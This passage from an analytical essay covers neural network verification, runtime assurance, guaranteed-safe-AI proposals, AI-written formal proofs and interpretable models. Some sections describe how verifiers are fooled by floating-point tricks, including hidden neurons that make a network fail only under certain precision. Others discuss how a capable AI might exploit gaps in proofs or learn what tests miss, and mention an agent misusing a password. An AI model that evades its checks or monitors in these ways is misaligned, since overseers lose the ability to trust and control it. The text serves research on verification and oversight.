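Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this definition that attempts to certify robustness are futile. No classifier that uses at least two categories can satisfy the definition if its inputs vary continuously. A path from an input in one category to an input in another can be divided into steps no longer than ε, and at least one of those steps must change the answer. In the example above, 0.6945 and 0.6946 get different answers, and moving the boundary would only give a different pair of nearby inputs different answers.

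The argument correctly rules out one fixed distance for all inputs, including genuinely borderline ones, but "futile" is too strong. A certificate can instead give each input its own distance, which may be tiny near a boundary. Randomised smoothing can compute that distance for a new image when it arrives, so a hospital could send a scan to a doctor whenever the distance was too small. This partly answers Goodfellow and Papernot's complaint that nobody can list future inputs. However, a certified distance does not make the answer correct. At 0.6, the small classifier wrongly answers 0, and no change smaller than 0.09 would alter that.

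Useful global properties do exist for networks with a few inputs that have a clear meaning, such as the aircraft networks. Ladner and colleagues describe another benchmark, in which networks mark which states of a controlled machine are safe. The verifier has to show that, within stated bounds, every state marked safe violates no constraint and is followed by another safe state. Three verifiers settled all 12 questions, proving six and refuting six.

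These proofs also need a mathematical description of how the machine moves. In a related benchmark on the stability of a small drone, this description is a second neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. The proof therefore applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate, which experiments have to establish.

### The network that actually runs

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many images they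 process at once.

Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases as its input rises, but whose 32-bit version sometimes does.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit such errors. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each network, they chose 32 images that the verifier MIPVerify had reported as robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just reported it as robust, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer. Finally, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values, which run from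 0 to 1, and kept those that helped change the answer.

They tried this on five standard ways of computing the same network, making 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image that changed the network's answer although the verifier had reported that no such image existed. The fastest method, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

This refutes the verifier's guarantee, but the practical danger to an ordinary network seems small, because Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness very finely to bring each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, avoided these false proofs. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary would not guarantee the same protection with every verifier, because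 a network can magnify rounding errors. They built a network that did so, and CROWN gave false proofs for it too.

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added neurons to a digit classifier that calculate sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result depends on the precision or the order of addition, and it determines whether the network gives right or wrong answers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor with the common software PyTorch, was 0.11% accurate when it received one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it received ten.

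Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. Each missed at least two of the hidden faults, including one triggered by a change of precision. Several of the verifiers allow for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact answer, which Szász and colleagues call theoretical soundness. Practical soundness would require the bounds to contain every answer the running network might give.

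These results matter to a company that accepts a network from a stranger because of a proof. They are less worrying for a developer who trained the network, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such finely balanced sums. Running a few test images on the computer where the network will be used would also reveal the fault in the published examples, though an attacker could make it subtler by changing only a few answers. The other fault that all the verifiers missed depended on an unusual order of addition and did not appear in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried.

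### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. On the much-studied aircraft networks in the 2026 competition, the verifier ACT still gave three wrong answers and nnenum gave one. Agate had the most errors of any entrant, with 955 in the regular track. Its developer says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample is fairly harmless, because anyone can run the network on it and see that it fails. A false proof is more dangerous, because users have no comparably simple way to check it.

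The competition therefore includes benchmarks for testing verifiers. One encodes 100 random logic puzzles of the kind used to show that verification is hard. The researcher who built it knows which 50 have a solution, and therefore the right answer for each. Another hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, so a verifier can't safely treat its own failed attack as proof that a property holds. These are good tests, but a verifier that passes them may still fail on another network.

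Rounding sometimes makes it unclear which answer is right. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly, but its output may miss the required condition by up to 0.0001. A verifier that submits a counterexample relying on this tolerance gets full points, and another verifier that reported a proof for the same question keeps its points too. Ladner and colleagues admit that fixing the software version makes these borderline results repeatable but does not settle which answer is right in general.

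### How large a network, and how strong a property?

By 2026, researchers had certified image classifiers with up to two billion parameters, but only for a weak property and only because they had built the networks for the purpose. The method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K × d. If a network answers "yes" when its output f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative, an attacker must change the output by at least |f(x)| to reverse the answer. No change to the input smaller than

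|f(x)| / K

can do this. For a deep network, one can get a valid K by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the product may be far too large. The network |x1 − x2| has a true constant of √2, or about 1.41. Its layers have constants of 2 and √2, which multiply to 2.83, so the guaranteed distance is half what it should be. With dozens of layers, such losses can make the guarantee worthless.

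*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this loss by using layers that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so that each has a constant of 1. Its largest network, with two billion parameters, classified 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its certified accuracy was 41.2% for a distance of 36/255, which would let an attacker change a single colour value by 36 on the scale of 0 to 255, and 22.4% for a distance of 1. This is impressive engineering, but size contributed less than one might expect, since an earlier network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7% at the smaller distance with the help of extra synthetic images.

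In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues replaced attention with a simpler step that shifts information between neighbouring parts of the image. LipNeXt is therefore not a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which relies on attention. Attention calculates from the input how strongly each part should influence the others, then multiplies the parts by those strengths. This multiplication is hard to bound because both factors depend on the input. For example, x × x changes faster and faster as x grows, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

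The competition's vision transformers use attention, but they are very far from a useful transformer. Their designers made them very small, with two or three layers, and replaced a standard normalisation step with another kind. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the questions concern changes of at most 1 out of 255 to each pixel value. The 62% of questions that α,β-CROWN answered understates how well it can do on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, because the designers removed the images that were easy to verify.

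The following table compares properties that verifiers have checked with the sizes of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safe states lead only to safe states, anywhere within stated bounds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | Limits on the advice over large regions of possible encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after tiny changes to one image |
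| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one and all pixels of one image |
| LipNeXt | 1–2 billion | Same answer within a small distance of one image |

The strong properties have been proved for small networks, partly because larger ones take more computing time to verify. It is also easier to say what a network should do when its inputs are speeds and distances than when they are pixels.

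Language models are difficult for both reasons. In the competition's benchmark on sentences, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, but the proof covers only a separate, tiny classifier that uses the list to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. To define X, researchers reworded a sentence in many ways, some of them with another language model, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new rewording might fall outside the box, and parts of the box may correspond to no sentence.

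None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that writes text. The property "the chatbot never gives harmful medical advice" has the same problem as the pedestrian example, because nobody can define harmful advice as a set of strings. We can define some narrower properties exactly, such as "the model never prints a particular password." But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, and a verifier would need useful bounds on a very large network's output for all of them.

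### From ordinary language to a formal statement

Even when a precise specification is possible, someone has to translate what people want into it. The competition's original file format made this harder. It had no complete definition, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the programs differed subtly. It also couldn't express properties that compare two runs of a network, such as "swapping the inputs does not change the output". A new version, released in 2026, can express such properties and has a formal grammar, which removes ambiguity about what a file means. Someone still has to judge whether the file describes what people wanted.

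Mathematicians have the same difficulty with proof checkers such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) stresses that a checker confirms the formal argument it receives, not the ordinary-language text that the argument is supposed to translate. In one example, a user gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked for a translation into Lean. The chatbot produced a correct proof, which Lean accepted, but the user's proof was still wrong.

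Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that as automated provers improve, a mistake becomes more likely to be in the formal statement than in the proof. Checking a translation by proving it logically equivalent to a version experts already trust is too lenient, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent, however different their subjects. With some prompts, a language model "proved" the equivalence of about two in five pairs of statements with different meanings. Li and colleagues instead require a chain of permitted steps that turns one statement into the other, and their method accepted none of the 104 mismatched pairs.

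This is progress for mathematics, where there may be a trusted formal version to compare with. There is none for the pedestrian, so people have to judge the specification itself.

### How verification can answer these objections

The numerical problems have known remedies. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own errors never make a bound too tight. If it also follows the deployed network's precision and order of addition, its bounds cover the running network. Szász and colleagues expect practical soundness to require strong assumptions of this kind. A manufacturer that controls an aircraft's hardware and software could probably meet them, but a company that runs its network on whatever processors are available could not. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for guarantees based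 on Lipschitz constants.

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the numbers a network can use. If every activation is a multiple of s and every weight is a multiple of t, then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s × t. When the rounding error is less than half that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer, so the network that runs matches the one in the proof. However, researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

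The most promising remedy for bugs in verifiers is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a second, much simpler program can check. For the property f ≤ 0.3 in the previous section, the certificate might list the two cases and the bound in each, and the checker would only need to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. Users would then have to trust the checker rather than the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal of the competition, so most users still have to trust the verifier. ACT includes a simpler safeguard, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds ACT has calculated. This can expose a faulty bound but cannot show that all bounds are right.

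Researchers have also begun to learn specifications from data. In one benchmark, a generative network takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers describing how to slant it, and draws the slanted digit. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network, and checks that the classifier is right for every slant in a stated range. This guarantee is closer to what people want than one about small changes to individual pixels. But it covers only the images the generator can draw. If the generator draws slanted digits badly, the proof is about the wrong images, so the learned specification needs testing, much as the classifier did.

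Measured specifications avoid that problem but can be very narrow. A benchmark for indoor robots uses detailed room scans to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The movements it covers are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Defenders of verification can also point out that explanations have a specification problem, though it usually goes unstated. A heat map can show that a network relies on the pavement when it detects pedestrians, but someone must still decide whether it should. As the earlier examples showed, there is often no correct feature attribution until someone specifies the question. Verification at least requires people to write the property down, so others can criticise it. In one of the aircraft properties, counterexamples revealed a mistake.

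Explanation also faces this problem, but not to the same extent as proof. People can recognise a pedestrian, or a bad reason for an answer, without being able to define either. Testing and explanation can use that ability one case at a time, while a proof needs the definition in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, didn't need a specification about blue padding to find that a network was using it to recognise aeroplanes.

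## Can the system around an unverified network be proved safe?

Engineers can prove something about a machine without verifying the network inside it, because they can write a formula for the distance a vehicle needs to stop, even though nobody can write one for a pedestrian. Some researchers want to extend this approach to much more powerful AI systems, which would act only when a proof showed that the result would be acceptable. For some network outputs, including software and mathematics, a program can check each output instead.

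### A simple controller that can take over

In runtime assurance, an unverified controller, often a neural network, runs a machine most of the time. A monitor checks many times a second whether the machine is about to leave the set of states from which a simple backup controller can always keep it safe. If it is, the backup takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed an early version called the Simplex architecture. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which can both be short, ordinary programs.

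For example, suppose a network drives a delivery robot towards a wall. The robot can brake at b = 4 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to a = 2, and the monitor runs every T = 0.1 seconds. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the robot is in the safe region if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b)

Testing only this condition would be too late, because the network keeps control until the next check and might accelerate. The monitor therefore lets the network continue only if the robot would still be able to stop after a further 0.1 seconds at full acceleration:

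d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 4 metres per second, the right-hand side is about 2.62 metres. Braking takes 2 metres, and the other 62 centimetres allow for whatever the network might do before the next check.

The proof has two cases. If the test succeeds, the robot will still be in the safe region at the next check, whatever the network does. If the test fails, the backup brakes, and the robot stops before the wall because it was in the safe region. So a robot that starts in the safe region never hits the wall. The proof would be the same for a network with a billion parameters or one that chose its actions at random.

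The US Air Force has used the same principle on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the unverified controller. A computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to avoid the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre itself. The system has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. This record is good evidence for the architecture, but it does not prove the architecture safe.

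The robot's guarantee depends on the monitor knowing d and v. If another network estimates the distance from camera images, the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. The guarantee also depends on the brakes. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the backup would still start braking 2.62 metres from the wall, and the robot would hit it at about 2.4 metres per second. An engineer could design for the weaker braking, but the robot would then have to begin braking 4.82 metres away, and might be useless in a crowded building.

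The system also needs a safe action to fall back on. A robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. The proof covers only safety, which is one part of reliability. If a delivery robot's network always steered towards a wall, the system around it would prevent a crash, but the robot would never deliver a parcel. Developers would therefore still have to test how well the network does its job.

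### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combines this approach with most of the others. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. Developers have to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and check that the trained network is accurate and stable. They then have to check the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, since it can differ from the trained network.

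EASA asks for explanations for two groups. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to find out why a system behaved as it did. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can understand and rely on, in suitable detail and early enough to use. The second requirement is harder to meet, because clinicians in experiments often followed bad predictions even when given explanations, and a pilot may have only seconds to decide. A sensible rule would require evidence that pilots make better decisions with the explanations.

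In the paper, EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to understand a network well enough and may have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as monitoring the network's output and handing over to a conventional backup, as in runtime assurance. EASA therefore treats explanation as one safeguard among several. In November 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications based on this guidance.

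### From a robot to guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), generalises the method to AI systems that could affect much more than a single robot could. The general method requires three things: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the robot, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is "never touch the wall", and the proof is the two-case argument.

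Few important systems are so predictable, so the world model can include probabilities. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British programme based on these ideas, suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For an AI that proposes plans for a power grid, that could mean

P(blackout | plan) ≤ P(blackout | no action) + ε

where ε is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. The verifier could check each plan before anyone carries it out, without examining the network that wrote it.

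If a network controls the grid continuously, the proof has to cover an endless series of actions. One way to do this is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as long as the controller works. Suppose x is how far the grid's frequency is from its target, and the network's corrections always reduce x by at least a fifth per step. Then V(x) = x² falls to at most 64% of its previous value at each step, and a deviation that starts within the limit stays within it. The verifier therefore has to check only one step from every permitted x. Finding a suitable V may be very hard for complicated systems, so Ammann wants to train networks to propose one and have a small, trusted program check it.

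Tegmark and Omohundro went further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human ability across most kinds of thinking). Proofs could constrain even a very intelligent AI, because no system can do what is mathematically impossible. They propose, for example, computer chips that would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys stated rules. An AI could find the proof, and people wouldn't have to trust or understand that AI, because a simple program can check the proof.

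An intelligent system might do something that the proof's assumptions wrongly exclude. Attackers have defeated correct-looking guarantees for image classifiers by exploiting rounding errors that the verifier left out. A more capable system would presumably be better at finding such gaps, so rigorous mathematics does not show that proving the surrounding system safe is enough, let alone that it is the only approach that could work.

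### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The most important objection, which Andrew Dickson makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof's conclusion applies to the world only as far as its symbols describe the world accurately. The equations for a braking robot are good enough, but many of the dangers people worry about involve processes such as a new virus's effect on the human body, for which nobody has an adequate model. Even with such a model, people would have to measure the starting conditions and repeatedly check that the real equipment still matched its description in the proof.

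One reply is that engineers rarely need an exact model. The robot's proof holds for any braking force of at least 4, so nobody has to predict the exact force. Ammann's programme likewise calls for models that can represent ignorance, for instance by giving a range of probabilities when there isn't enough evidence for a single figure. The plan also includes comparing new observations with the model while a system is running, so that people find out when the model no longer matches reality.

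These replies are good where physics or long experience supplies a dependable limit. Even then, they restrict what the system can do, as with the robot that must brake 4.82 metres from every wall. For a new virus, there may be no useful limit to put in the model. A laboratory could instead restrict its machines to DNA sequences on an approved list. A program can enforce that rule without a model of the human body, but the rule would also block much legitimate research, and someone would have to decide which sequences to approve. Monitoring may also warn too late, since some mistakes do their damage the first time they happen.

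Dickson's objection is strong when the goal is to prove that a general-purpose AI will do no harm in the world. It doesn't count against proofs about simple machines with well-understood physics, and it is weakest for software, because a program is already a set of symbols.

### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. ARIA planned to use AI on real tasks under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains that ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. The programme has £59 million in funding and is due to end in late 2027.

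ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had changed a great deal by late 2026. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described how, shortly before applications closed, he cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI. Commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

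It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The argument for them depended on the assumption that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and this proved false. Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

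The programme's applications are now mainly in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, including systems that contain AI agents and code running on millions of Android devices. One of the earlier projects interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described, which is useful groundwork but still far from an AI running a supply chain under a guarantee.

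ARIA gave up the original plan because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not because anyone had tried the method and seen it fail. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work. But this programme will probably not produce the missing evidence, because it has moved from problems where Dickson's objection is strongest to problems where it is weakest.

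Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes another encouraging precedent. DARPA installed formally verified software in a helicopter's flight control computer and invited expert hackers to attack it, and they failed to take control. But experts had to write the proofs by hand, which made this kind of verification too expensive for most software.

### AI has made software proofs much cheaper

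CompCert, a program that translates the programming language C into machine instructions, shows how much work these proofs used to take. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), proving that its translations preserve a program's meaning took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

Language models can now do much of this work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early report from Galois, found that Claude could complete many difficult steps alone but needed an expert to manage the whole proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave models 423 specifications and asked them to write Lean programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0%, using up to 50 model calls per specification. Yao notes that verified software was still rare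 in commercial use.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a much larger project, carried out with a company called Theorem. The project started from OSS-Fuzz, which Google uses to test popular free software by fuzzing, or feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the library under test. Claude turned these tests into specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). At CompCert's rate, people would have needed almost 13,000 years to write that many lines, although Claude's proofs are probably much wordier than an expert's.

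Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing can't establish this, because even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to inputs of less than 64 megabytes. They also apply to mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time and include all their code in a single file. Claude wrote the proofs about the compiled machine instructions, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them, and Rocq checked each one.

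Where the property was false, the attempt to prove it exposed the fault. RBC-Ukraine lists several that had escaped ordinary testing for years:

- a counter in a decompression program that could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its allotted memory
- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory
- a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order in which the program handled its files
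- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular program for reading the XML file format
- a logic error that allowed a restriction on loading files to be bypassed

Claude then corrected faults and proved the property for the corrected programs, which greatly reduced the labour of verification. The project also avoided much of the specification problem, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. But not crashing is a far weaker property than CompCert's, since a decompression program that always returned the wrong file could satisfy it.

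Proving stronger properties requires someone to state what each program should do, and an experiment on finding bugs suggests how much this matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. When the model tried to argue in ordinary language that the code was correct, it found eight bugs on its own and all 21 when researchers told it which rule to check. When it reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. Working out the rule was evidently harder for the model than noticing that a program broke it.

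### What "formally verified" can mean

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that nobody should call software "formally verified" without saying which properties have been proved. People could once assume that a verified compiler or operating system had met a demanding standard, because a proof took years and other experts examined it closely. Now that AI can produce proofs in bulk, a program might be called verified when only a trivial property has been proved.

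Keles also points out that a bug report, like a verifier's counterexample, is easier to judge than a proof. A single mistake in a definition, in the model of the computer or in the proof checker can invalidate a proof. Working with machine instructions means people don't have to trust the compiler or the rules of each programming language, but they still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

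*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error that attackers often exploit, in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime. According to the results quoted on the weblog jmason.ie, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code, and both of the bugs found were outside what the proofs covered. The proof held for the code it covered, but a user who relied on the word "verified" would still have had a vulnerable program.

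Some software cannot be proved safe. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine should do, but a good seat depends on comfort and taste. Similarly, they can prove that a button always responds within a tenth of a second, but not that the screen makes sense to users.

### Checking the output instead of the network

Claude wrote all these software proofs, and nobody had to know how it found them. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whether they come from a mathematician, a neural network or a random number generator. A bad network wastes time and money because fewer of its proofs are accepted, but it cannot get a false theorem past the checker. An opaque network can therefore be highly unreliable while the results that people use are reliable.

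The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step, and that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through it and had full confidence in the result. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says he doesn't understand the proof yet, but notes that the computer is much pickier than he is. Mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true without an explanation, but they still want one so they can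 understand why.

The proof checker must be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a flaw in Lean that made two ways of running the same code give different answers. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and completed the repair within five days. People have also written independent versions of Lean's proof-checking kernel in several programming languages, and these are unlikely to all share the same bug.

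A checker that is only usually right gives much less protection. If a network submits enough faulty programs, one will probably pass by luck. A network that learns from its failures could do better than chance by learning what the tests miss. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

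Many outputs besides proofs are easy to check. A program can confirm that a timetable has no clashes, that a route is open and short enough, or that a proposed solution satisfies an equation. In each case, someone can define a correct answer, and checking an answer takes much less work than finding it.

Most of the networks in the dispute about explanation produce outputs that are hard to check. If a network classifies an X-ray as showing pneumonia, no program can confirm this from the X-ray except another classifier, whose output would be just as hard to check. Doctors may be able to check with further tests, but testing every patient would defeat the purpose of the network. A bank finds out whether a borrower will repay only after making the loan, and never finds out about the applicants it refuses. When a chatbot gives advice on a divorce or summarises a long report, people can disagree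 about what a correct answer would be. An AI agent can also cause harm on the way to a correct answer, for instance by using someone else's password to get data, and checking the answer would not reveal this.

Cryptography can also prove which language model generated a chatbot's reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that does this. In a trial with a model of 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds, but each graphics processor did only about 1/72 of its usual work. The proof doesn't show whether the reply is true, but it could help an auditor confirm that a company serves its customers the same model it tested.

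Developers can sometimes replace a task whose output can't be checked with one whose output can. For example, they can ask a network to write a steering program for a robot, along with a proof that the program never steers the robot into a wall. If the proof checks out, the robot can run the program without the network. Developers can't do the same for the part that recognises pedestrians, because the proof would need a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody has.

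## Can networks be designed so that they need less explaining?

Even when developers can't formally define a pedestrian, they can choose what kind of model detects one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that they should choose models people can read for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. Her reasons are that post-hoc explanations of opaque models are unreliable, that readable models are often just as accurate, and that there is a technical reason to expect such models to exist. The evidence that readable models are as accurate is much stronger for tabular data than for images and text.

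### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin reasons that if an explanation agreed with a model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation of a truly opaque model must therefore be wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

This is a good objection to explanations that try to reproduce a model's outputs, as LIME's linear model does near one input. Neither it nor Afroogh and colleagues' similar argument counts against true statements about part of a model's behaviour.

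Rudin's other complaint is more serious, because better agreement wouldn't resolve it. Two models can give nearly the same outputs while using different features. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to score the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this may be a mistake, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. If the effect of age on the score is curved, a linear model will get that effect wrong at some ages, and may use race to correct part of the error even if COMPAS never uses race.

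Explanations of image classifications usually give too little information. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for one photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Rudin grants, however, that explanations can expose some faults. One network recognised pneumonia partly from the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine, and Rudin says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

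### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin's best-known example is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

error rate + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard search problem, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

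On data from Broward County in Florida, the three rules made both kinds of error about as often as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one.

The comparison shows that courts gain little from COMPAS's complexity, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. Future arrests may also be so hard to predict that every model does about equally badly.

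In a 2018 competition on credit data, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature, so a reader can see each feature's effect in a graph. It predicted defaults as well as the opaque models and won a prize. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models led the team to correct the data, which improved performance much more.

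In the 1990s, a neural network for rating the risk of pneumonia patients scored 0.86, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while a standard linear method scored 0.77. The team still didn't use the network, because a readable model trained on the same data had learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk, and the network might have learned the same rule. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues matched the network's score with an additive model that also allowed pairs of features to interact. Doctors could see the asthma rule in the model's graphs and remove it.

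These are successes that researchers chose to report, and opaque methods have improved since. Hollmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned tree-based models on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Nobody can follow how TabPFN reaches its predictions, so it is less certain than it was in 2018 that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones.

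*Stop comparing spells* presents a hypothetical case where the trade-off between readability and performance is real. A readable model that uses five measurements detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests, and an opaque one that uses hundreds detects 85%. The paper argues, among other replies, that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose today. The hospital would also need to know how many false alarms each model gives, since any model can detect more cardiac arrests by raising the alarm more often.

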